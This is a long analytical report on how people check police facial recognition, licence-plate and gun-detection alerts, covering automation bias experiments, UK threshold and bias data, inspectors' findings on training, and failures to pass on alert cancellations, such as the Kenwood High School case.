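Besides a candidate's face, police software may display a score and whatever the database holds about the candidate, including past offences. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both kinds of information on 149 adults in the United States. In each of two searches, participants compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with three candidates, rated each one's similarity from 1 to 7, and then chose the offender or answered "none of them". The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet, so "none of them" was always the right answer.

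In one search, the screen showed the three men with scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. In the other, it showed each man with one of three descriptions, also assigned at random: he had committed similar crimes, he had already been in prison when this crime took place, or he had served in the Coast Guard.

| Information on the screen | Average similarity rating | Times chosen as the offender |
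|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 43 |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 19 |

The scores changed people's ratings of how similar the faces were but not whom they chose. The biographies' overall effect on the ratings was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), but people chose the man with the criminal record about twice as often as either of the others.

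Scores may still be harmful. All three scores were high, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing, say, a 98 beside a 40. A distorted rating might also matter later, for example if an examiner wrote "strong resemblance" in a report to a detective who had not compared the pictures. The experiment also does not prove that biographies influence people more than scores, because the men with scores were all white and the men with biographies were all black. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race, so they may have been more open to suggestion when comparing the black men's faces.

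Twenty-two people chose a man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. The volunteers were not very attentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen. Inattention probably weakened the effect of the random information, but it may also have led people to choose an innocent man more often than a careful examiner would. About three-quarters of those who completed the search with scores chose an innocent man, as did 57% of those who completed the search with biographies.

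### What volunteers can tell us about police examiners

Carragher and Hancock, Mueller, Kokje, and Stewart and Kukucka all tested students or members of the public, who have less practice and less at stake than trained examiners. The volunteers in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, for example, earned £2.50 for about 18 minutes' work, and their mistakes could not send anyone to jail.

Such experiments are good for establishing causes. Stewart and Kukucka assigned the criminal record at random, so the record, not the man's face, must have drawn people towards him. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often a particular police unit will be wrong. Lists of dozens of candidates and blurred stills would make the work harder than in the laboratory, while careful selection of staff and more time for each comparison would make it easier.

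Doing the job does not by itself make someone good at it. In a 2014 study that Carragher and Hancock describe, passport officers were no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers scored anywhere from 57% to 95%. Specialist facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, do reliably better, according to Mueller and colleagues. Some ordinary people are also very good. In the first of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 30 of the 94 students beat the algorithm's accuracy on a set of pairs that they judged without help. A force could therefore gain a lot by testing applicants before it lets them check matches. (Training is a separate matter, with weaker evidence behind it.)

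Specialists still make many mistakes on difficult searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professional facial examiners in simulated searches, using better pictures than police usually have. Some evidence suggests that examiners are more cautious than novices about saying that two faces match, which would protect innocent candidates.

Skill at comparing faces may not protect an examiner from suggestion. The best evidence that Stewart and Kukucka cite comes from fingerprints, where examiners also choose from a list ranked by software. In 2012, Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled such lists before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it matched. In an earlier study, examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgements after researchers led them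 to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Comparing fingerprints is different from comparing faces, but these examiners were professionals doing their usual work, and they made errors similar to the volunteers'.

### Does a second examiner help?

Police often answer doubts about one examiner by adding another. Suppose that each examiner wrongly accepts 30% of the innocent candidates. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

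0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

If the second examiner copies the first, the two still let through 30% of innocent candidates, and the extra signature adds confidence without reducing errors. An examiner who copies half the time and judges independently the other half lets through 15 of every 100 innocent candidates by copying and another 4.5 by mistake, or about 20 in total.

Even two examiners who never speak to each other may not achieve 9%, because some faces would fool almost anyone. Imagine that 20 of 100 innocent candidates are close lookalikes, whom each examiner accepts 90% of the time, and that the examiners accept the other 80 only 15% of the time. Each examiner still accepts 30 of the 100. But the number that both accept is

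20 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 18.

| How the second examiner decides | Innocent candidates who pass both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Independently, with all faces equally hard | 9 |
| Independently, but with 20 close lookalikes | 18 |
| By copying half the time | about 20 |
| By always copying | 30 |

A third independent examiner would reduce the 18 only to about 15, because nearly everyone who remains is a lookalike. This is likely in a face search because the software selects candidates who resemble the probe image. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* cites work by Dowsett and colleagues in which real pairs of people did no better than their better member, or did worse than independent errors would predict.

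Adding a second examiner also means rejecting more true matches. If each examiner independently rejects 20% of true matches and both must accept a match, only 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% are accepted. The rule makes the unit stricter as a whole, much as telling one operator to be more cautious would. Losing those matches may be worthwhile when the result could be an arrest, but a force should know that the rule has this effect.

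The European two-person rule could therefore remove a large share of the errors, though a smaller share of those involving lookalikes, if the second person does not know the first person's answer. If the second person may simply add a signature to that answer, the rule may remove almost no errors.

### What to hide from an examiner, and for how long

These experiments support hiding information that can mislead examiners until they have written down an answer, though scores, biographies and a colleague's verdict each need different handling. Stewart and Kukucka recommend Linear Sequential Unmasking—Expanded, which keeps irrelevant information from examiners and delays relevant information that might bias them. They also recommend blind verification, in which a second examiner does not know what the first decided.

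Examiners should see the software's score after they record their own decision. Hiding it permanently would waste information, because the software is often better than the person at comparing good pictures. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier work in which researchers combined independent judgements from people and algorithms and got better results than either achieved alone. Combining judgements this way only works if the person decides before seeing the score. The examiner could compare Carter with the robber, record "different", and then see that the software gave Carter a high score. If the examiner changed the answer, the log would show both answers and what came between them.

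Mueller and her colleagues found that scores left people less biased than verdicts alone did, but they didn't compare scores with a blind first decision. Their finding is more useful for deciding what to show examiners after that decision, when a score near the threshold could warn them that the match is doubtful. Even then, the score may not help them catch a wrong match. In Kokje's third experiment, with 75 people, adding scores to the verdicts helped slightly when the algorithm was right and not at all when it was wrong.

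The order of the list reveals much the same information as the scores, so the software should shuffle it. This is practical with ten candidates, but with 200 the examiner would have to study every face with equal care, and long lists already lead to more mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time and reminding the examiner that the offender may not be among them.

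The examiner should not see criminal records at all, because they are not evidence that two pictures show the same face. Suppose Carter has an old conviction for robbery, and knowing about it persuades the examiner that he looks like the man in the still. The detective then writes that Carter matches the still and has a record for robbery. The file appears to contain two separate reasons to suspect him, but both rest on the conviction.

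The detective needs the biography because it may show that Carter was in prison on the day of the robbery. The examiner needs some facts about the photograph, such as when police took it. Alvi Choudhury's custody picture was more than four years old, and an examiner who did not know that could not have allowed for any change in his appearance.

In the experiment reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, as Kokje and colleagues describe it, people performed equally well whether they believed the advice came from software or from another person. So if a unit hides the computer's opinion from a second examiner, it has little reason to leave the first examiner's opinion on the form. The first examiner's opinion is the hardest to hide, and removing the name and signature is not enough. If only accepted matches go to a second examiner, that examiner knows on receiving a file that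 someone has already said yes. The unit would have to mix in candidates whom the first examiner rejected, and a supervisor would compare the two answers only after both were in.

Examiners can't review the candidates without being influenced by the software's results, because the software selected every face for its resemblance to the offender. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding similar faces of people who could not have committed the crime, for instance because they had died before it. An examiner who knew that some of the people shown were certainly innocent would have less reason to assume that one of them must be the offender.

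No experiment described here compared blind and informed examiners in a working police unit, so the number of wrongful arrests that blind examination would prevent is unknown. The case for it rests on experiments in which random labels swayed volunteers and shuffled lists swayed fingerprint examiners, and on the arithmetic of copied errors. It would require extra staff time and some software changes. It would not protect a lookalike whom two careful people both mistake for the robber, so police would still need evidence that does not depend on his face.

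## What must operators understand about the system, and do they?

An operator can compare two faces carefully and still give a match too much weight, because its value as evidence also depends on the search that produced it. British officials have relied heavily on operators to understand this. In December 2025 the Home Office admitted that the national face-search software returned more false matches for some groups than for others, but argued that trained people reviewed every result. Eleven months later, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know they needed more than a match before acting.

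### What a sound check depends on

Operators need to know what a score means on their own system. Robert Dillon's "93% match" shows what can happen when an investigator has nothing to compare a score with. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, using thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. Scores on the Idemia software due to replace it run into the thousands. An officer who knows that 0.9 is a high score on the old system will have to learn what counts as a high score on the new one.

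The threshold affects how much it means for someone to appear on the list. When the laboratory searched for people who were not in its database of about 180,000 images, the Cognitec software returned at least one candidate in 32.6% of searches at a threshold of 0.70 and in none at 0.90. Without knowing the setting, an operator can't tell whether Carter's presence on the list is remarkable. The operator could also misread an empty list as proof that the robber is not in the database, although at 0.90 the software missed about 8% of the people who were in it.

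Operators also need to know whom the database contains. The national database has about 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), so a robber whom police have never arrested is probably not in it. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches (2%) across the national database and a separate one of child-abuse images. An operator who assumes that the robber must be there will look for the best candidate instead of asking whether all of them are wrong. Some people also appear in several custody pictures, so Carter could fill three places on the list and still be only one candidate.

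Poor pictures cause errors that a careful comparison may not reveal. Inspectors found that officers had uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. When a frame contains several faces, the software can search for the wrong person. This happened even in laboratory tests, where a small face in the background sometimes caused a false recognition. For 28 pictures with odd results, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and search again. An operator who did not know about this problem might accept an accurate match to a bystander instead of the suspect.

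The quality of the custody photograph matters as well as that of the crime-scene still. In Scotland, reviewers told the police to improve the resolution of their custody images before joining any new matching service, according to Police Professional's *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*.

False matches also affect some groups more than others, and the pattern varies between algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* describes American tests of 189 algorithms in 2019, which found generally higher false-positive rates for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. With the new Idemia software, by contrast, the significant differences at one loose setting were between age groups. Operators therefore need the figures for the system and setting they use, because a general warning that facial recognition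 can be biased isn't much help.

Finally, operators and detectives must know that a match is only a lead. A detective who thinks it proves identity has no reason to get Carter's phone records. This is probably the most dangerous misunderstanding, because independent evidence can still clear an innocent person after everyone has misread the score and misjudged the faces.

### The threshold police raised and then lowered

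British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national facial recognition software was biased, more than a year before the public did. The National Physical Laboratory had tested it with pictures of 401 volunteers. The columns for each group show how often a search for someone from that group returned a different person when the person sought was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found, when present | Wrong person returned, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
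|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for black women, 0.4% for black men and 0.1% for white women. Only 60 black women took part, so the figure for them is imprecise. The laboratory's standard error implies a true rate of roughly 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for white women. Searches for people under 42 also returned more false matches than searches for older people.

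These errors endanger innocent people in the database, rather than the unknown person in the still. The software may put one of them on the list, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the still. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed if police submitted pictures of each group in proportion to its arrests. White men would account for about 69% of the pictures but 29% of the people wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men would account for 7% of the pictures and 27% of the people wrongly ranked first.

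After learning of the bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces, raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on the council's documents, that this greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the NPCC then lowered the threshold.

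The NPCC quickly reversed the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, drawing on the inspectors' report, says that the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month. Wilding and Boffey say the reversal came the month after the increase. Both accounts could be right if the NPCC ordered the increase in October and announced it in November.

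Of every 100 searches, 42 that would previously have returned at least one person now returned no one. Some of those searches lost a real offender and others lost only innocent lookalikes, but the figure of 42 includes both. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 of every 100 true matches. Crime-scene stills tend to produce lower scores, so police probably lost a larger share. That makes the police complaint plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the missing results were useful.

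The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. However, the Home Office has said that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

Much of the dispute concerns the forces' defence that people would review the extra matches. If reviewers reliably reject innocent candidates, a looser setting finds more offenders and mainly takes more staff time. Otherwise, it exposes more innocent people, particularly black and Asian people, to investigation. The laboratory tested only the software, not the human review. Experiments on face matching give reason to doubt that reviewers are reliable, and because people find faces of another race harder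 to compare, white examiners may be least reliable with the candidates the software most often gets wrong.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the NPCC documents. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after such a search. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

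The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, because her staff had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Will the replacement fix it?

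The Home Office has chosen Idemia MBSS software for a new national service. It also had the option of updating the existing software. The national database ran a 2020 version of that software, whose manufacturer says later versions are more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Idemia algorithm made no errors at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981, so the National Physical Laboratory found no differences between groups in that range. It did find differences at lower and higher thresholds. At 2,010, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong person 8.2% of the time for those aged 21 to 29, compared with 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of the Asian people who were in the database but only 92.5% of the black people.

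The replacement is therefore much better, but its fairness still depends on the threshold setting. In a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), officials said that evidence from the tests and other sources would guide the recommended settings, and that police could consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If detectives again complain that blurred stills return too few candidates, police could lower the threshold, as they did in 2024. Operators would need to know that the threshold had changed and how this affected the error rates.

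The Home Office had planned operational tests for early 2026, and trials were still under way that November. The inspectors want the new national service, with mandatory training, in place by December 2027.

### What inspectors found in November 2026

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which examines police performance in England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. It published its findings that November in *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*.

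Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a possible match. Less experienced ones often had a weaker understanding, and some did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence, according to extracts in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update reports that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches.

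Investigators did not always look for corroboration before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software, which led to what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action". Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says the inspectors found that some officers treated scores as entirely accurate and made no further enquiries. Evidence from seven forces and a few cases is too limited to establish how often this happens across the country, but it does show that the safeguards the Home Office relied on sometimes failed.

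Most of the training was for the operators who search the database, and HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* notes that investigators did not always receive the training and support they needed. This matters because the harm comes from investigators' decisions. An operator may know that Carter is only a possible match and write that in the file, but the detective who reads it decides whether to arrest him.

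Some licensed users did not fully understand parts of the technology. *Police user insights on retrospective facial recognition* (2026), a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database published at the same time, found similar gaps. According to Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial-recognition training in the past year. About a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure whether it does.

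The 779 respondents were 13% of eligible users, so the results may not represent the rest. If officers interested in the technology were more likely to respond, knowledge among the others could be worse. Respondents who didn't recall training in the past year may still have been trained at some point. The answer about evidence is more troubling, because an officer who learned the rule years ago should still know it.

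In December 2025 the Home Office said police had reissued their established training and guidance in response to the bias. The survey suggests that the material reached too few people or that many did not remember it as training, unless they answered before it was reissued. HMICFRS recommended that the College of Policing review the training for database users by 30 June 2027 and put guidance into the national courses for investigators. Its 16 recommendations also include clear national standards.

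### Does training make people better at comparing faces?

A short lesson can teach a detective that a facial recognition match is not evidence, but it is much harder to teach someone to tell similar-looking people apart.

*Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) compared trainees' performance before and after professional courses. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. There was some evidence of improvement after a three-day course for specialists. A short course could therefore leave an officer more confident but no more accurate, which might make a mistaken match harder to question.

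What a course teaches also matters. Some courses have taught people to classify faces by shape, such as oval or round, but Towler, White and Kemp found in *Evaluating Training Methods for Facial Image Comparison* (2014) that this did not help. A face's apparent shape can change with the camera and the angle, so the same man's face may seem to have a different shape in two pictures.

Advice on where to look has had better results. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), Towler, Keshwa and colleagues told novices to concentrate on ears and facial marks such as scars and freckles, the features that expert examiners find most useful. Accuracy improved by 6%. The same advice would have directed the investigator to look for Dillon's scar. The advice helps less when a hat covers the ears or the still is too blurred to show a scar.

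People also improve when they learn whether their answers were right. In *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers this information after each comparison and found that the improvement carried over to new faces. Volunteers who had started out poorly improved most. Police work seldom provides such clear feedback. An operator who sends Carter's name to a detective may never hear what happened, and HMICFRS found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using searches. Even an arrest would be poor feedback, since it may result from the operator's mistake.

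### Choosing the right people, and setting a standard

Police can also choose people who are already good at the task, and there is experimental evidence that this can help. About a decade ago, Mike Neville, then a Metropolitan Police detective, founded a unit of super-recognisers there to compare CCTV pictures with custody photographs by eye. Neville now thinks technology is leading officers away from ordinary police work, according to the New Statesman (2026).

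*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared how well specialists and other people match faces. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). The researchers calculated each person's area under the curve, which is the chance that they rate a randomly chosen same-person pair above a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

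The median was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. Fingerprint examiners, who compare images for a living but do not specialise in faces, scored 0.76. Practice at careful comparison may therefore explain part, but not all, of the facial examiners' advantage over students.

The test doesn't show that training produced the rest of the examiners' advantage. People who were good with faces may have been more likely to become examiners, and those who were bad at the job may have left. The examiners could also spend far longer on each pair than an operator with a long candidate list. Super-recognisers did well without comparable forensic training, which strengthens the case for testing applicants.

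Standards for examiners mainly govern how they work. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of practitioners, recommends comparing faces feature by feature and recording similarities and differences. An operator can complete every item on a feature list and still misjudge a feature. The group also distinguishes the brief comparison an officer might make at a border from the review of a candidate list and from a full forensic examination. These distinctions could stop a force from presenting an operator's quick look at a candidate as an examiner's conclusion.

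### Knowing the limits and spotting the error

Knowing a system's error rates doesn't tell an operator which match is wrong, as the experiments that disclosed an algorithm's accuracy suggested. If police run 1,000 searches for black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 100 of the women are in the database, the laboratory's rates for the Cognitec software imply that it will find 99 of them. Of the other 900 searches, 9.9%, or about 89, will return a wrong person. So about 188 searches will return someone, and in 47% of them the right person won't be among the results.

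| Women in the pictures | 100 of 1,000 in the database | 500 of 1,000 in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 47% of results contain only wrong people | 9% |
| White | 1% | 0.1% |

The real percentages will differ, because police use worse pictures and a database about 100 times as large. But an operator who knew even roughly how often the people in police stills are in the database would understand why a candidate could be weak evidence. They would still have to pick out by eye which 89 of the 188 results were bad.

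An examiner who is good at telling faces apart may reject most lookalikes but treat the few she accepts as proven offenders, because nobody has told her that a match is only a lead. A force has to check both her ability to tell faces apart and her understanding of the law, since neither a face-matching test nor a written exam measures both.

Knowing the system's limits can still protect people when nobody spots an error, such as the mismatch in Carter's ears. An operator can refuse a still that is too dark, crop out the customer behind the robber, and tell the detective that the threshold is low and the robber may not be in the database. The detective can then insist on phone records or DNA before arresting anyone.

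## Who can reject a real-time alert, and does the rejection reach the officers on the street?

Real-time alerts leave officers little time to check them. A detective who doubts a face match can spend a week looking for phone records, but an officer near a camera van has to check a match before the passer-by walks out of sight. Officers responding to a gun alert may decide to draw their weapons before they have seen anyone. Someone can still override the alert, but that helps only if the officers on the street hear about it. In October 2025, police in Maryland handcuffed a schoolboy over a gun alert that school and police staff had cancelled about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

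### What an override consists of

Someone must have the power to reject the alert, and everyone else must know who that is. If several people have it, there is a better chance that one of them will notice a mistake, but they may disagree, so the agency needs a rule on whose decision stands.

The agency must also decide what happens if nobody acts on an alert. It can require a person to confirm each alert before officers respond, or it can send officers unless someone cancels. The first option may delay help in a real emergency if the reviewer has left the desk, while the second sends officers to false alarms that nobody cancels.

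The time a reviewer has to check an alert depends partly on the danger and partly on police tactics. The reviewer has only seconds to check an alert about a gunman in a school corridor, but an officer can often follow a suspected stolen car for a mile while reading its plate. What the reviewer can see also matters, because a video clip may settle a question that one blurred frame cannot.

A rejection has to reach everyone who has heard about the alert. This is easy if the reviewer decides before the system notifies anyone. If the system has already notified 15 people and one of them phones a sixteenth, the rejection has to reach all 16.

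Rejecting an alert can be riskier for the reviewer than accepting it. An officer may have to explain to a supervisor why he let a wanted man walk past, but may only have to apologise for stopping the wrong man for two minutes. If a force disciplines people only for missed offenders, it gives them a reason to accept doubtful alerts, even if its policy allows them to reject alerts.

### The officer beside the camera van

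In British live facial recognition deployments, police near the camera can reject an alert, according to POST. The formal default is that nothing happens to the passer-by unless an officer approaches them.

In the Metropolitan Police's early trials, officers did not always follow that default. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments in 2018 and 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could assess 42 alerts. After comparing the pictures, police judged 16 of these not credible. They tried to stop the people in the other 26 but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone.

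The Met's recent record is much better. From September 2024 to September 2025, its cameras raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that police arrested nobody after a false alert and that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke briefly to the other six.

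These figures are better evidence about the software and its settings than about the officers, who had only ten mistakes to catch all year. If officers had rejected the alerts for all four people whom police did not stop, the human check caught 40% of the errors before the person was questioned. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Some of the four may instead have walked away before an officer reached them.

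Even when an alert is correct, the officer must still decide what to do. The Met's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half apparently ended without one. For example, a watchlist may include people under court-imposed conditions, and an officer who finds such a person complying with them may have no grounds for arrest.

The officer also needs a way to end a mistaken stop. The Met's cameras wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a black anti-knife-crime campaigner, and officers held him for 30 minutes. According to the South East Londoner, they demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him although he had shown them several identity documents. He and the director of Big Brother Watch brought a legal challenge, which the High Court heard in January 2026.

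On that account, Thompson quickly gave officers evidence that did not depend on the camera, but they did not end the stop. Asking for a fingerprint makes an innocent person hand over more biometric data to correct the system's mistake, though police can fairly say that a wanted man might carry false papers and that a fingerprint is harder to fake. A force could reduce such disputes by deciding before a deployment which documents will normally end a stop and who must approve holding someone who has shown them.

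### When one officer takes the picture and judges the match

An operator in a van and an officer on the street may disagree about a live alert. With operator-initiated facial recognition, the same officer can take the picture, read the result and decide what to do, so there may be nobody else to object.

South Wales Police have used a facial recognition app since 2024, and the Met planned a six-month pilot with 100 officers, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. Supporters say officers can identify someone in the street instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station. The Met says it will immediately delete a person's biometric information if the search returns no match.

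Merseyside Police put the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports the force's statement that officers use it only after trying all other reasonable ways to identify someone. This should reduce the number of searches, but it makes a wrong result harder to challenge. By the time the officer takes out the phone, the person has usually refused to give a name or given one that the officer doesn't believe. If the app then returns the wrong name, the officer may dismiss the person's denial as another lie. Forces also say they can use the app on unconscious people, who cannot deny anything. In both situations the officer needs other evidence, such as a tattoo listed in the police record.

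West Midlands Police have searched with images from body-worn cameras "in real time". An officer at a protest could then receive a name for someone who doesn't know about the search and has had no chance to correct the name.

The main American example is Mobile Fortify, an app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to check people's identity and immigration status. An agent photographs the person and sends the picture to a government face-matching service. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search another database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* takes this sequence from a February 2025 privacy document. In this sequence, the agent takes fingerprints only when the face search finds nobody, so a person matched to the wrong record would not get the fingerprint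 check that could expose the error.

Congressman Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status. In his account, which Common Dreams quotes, an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. Under that wording, an officer can still accept the birth certificate but apparently breaks no rule by ignoring it. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, contrasts this with the widespread view in American law enforcement that face-recognition results need careful treatment.

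At least one case shows why officers should not treat a match as definitive. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a border official's testimony that officers used the app on a woman detained in Oregon in 2025 and got two different names, both wrong. The conflicting names should have alerted officers to a mistake even if she had no papers. ICE could require agents to disregard the app whenever repeated searches disagree, though this would not help someone whom the software consistently confuses with the same lookalike.

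ICE does not let people decline a scan by its facial recognition phone app, and the government will keep the photographs for 15 years, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

### A correct plate number on the wrong vehicle

In San Francisco in 2009, a licence-plate reader misread one character, and the sergeant who stopped Denise Green never read the whole plate. In Aurora, Colorado, the plate number matched the alert, but the alert was for a different vehicle.

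On 2 August 2020, Aurora officers responded to a hit on the plate of an SUV that Brittney Gilliam was using to take her daughter, sister and two nieces to a nail salon. The girls were aged 6 to 17. Officers with guns drawn ordered the family to lie face down in a car park and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. Police were looking for a motorcycle with the same plate number, but it was registered in Montana and Gilliam's SUV had Colorado plates. Prosecutors reviewed the stop and did not charge the officers, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

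An officer who compared every character on Gilliam's plate with the number in the alert would have found that they matched, so the check also has to cover the state and the vehicle.

| What the officer confirms | What this can reveal | Green's stop | Gilliam's stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character on the plate | The software misread it | Would have caught the error | Would have missed it |
| The state that issued the plate | Another state issued the same number | Would have missed it | Would have caught the error |
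| The type and make of vehicle | The hit concerns another vehicle, or someone has moved the plates | Would have caught the error | Would have caught the error |

Officers should also check that the vehicle is still wanted.

An alert can be right even when the vehicle doesn't match, because thieves put plates from one vehicle on another. If the plate and state match but the vehicle doesn't, the officer should look up the registration before dismissing the alert. In Gilliam's case the state was wrong too, so the alert gave officers no reason to connect her with the motorcycle.

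These checks take about a minute, and neither Green nor Gilliam was trying to escape. Officers who treat a hit as an emergency lose time they could have used to check it. They also tend to call for help, so several patrol cars may be on the way by the time someone notices the mistake, and the officers in every car need to hear that the alert was wrong.

### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

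On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. The school system used Omnilert software to search its camera footage for guns, and the software flagged the bag. An Omnilert employee reviewed the image and forwarded the alert to the school system.

The sequence below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman.

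| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says the alert was canceled after the search, but the joint statement and the state's inspector general for education say it was canceled before police arrived.

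Body-camera footage shows officers then handcuffing and searching Allen, but other details are in dispute. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the four boys say eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). No court has ruled on their claims.

The human check had worked within two minutes. The school system's procedure has its central safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive alerts "for awareness purposes". But anyone who had seen the picture could still phone a police officer, as the principal did.

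According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the boys' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation and questions whether she had the authority to do so. School officials say she did not know about the cancellation. If so, she did not mean to overrule her colleagues, but her call had the same effect. The inspector general's findings, reported by The Baltimore Banner, support the officials' account. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on her phone, which could cause someone to miss the cancellation text. She noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

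The cancellation also did not reach the officers who responded, although a police sergeant had helped to make it. Fifteen people had received the original alert, ten of them in the police department, and the system sent the cancellation to the same people. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to other police. A screenshot still shows a possible gun after someone cancels the alert.

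A dispatcher could have caught the mistake by asking the central safety office whether the alert was still active. The dispatcher could have sent officers while waiting for an answer and radioed the correction to them on the way, so asking need not have delayed the response.

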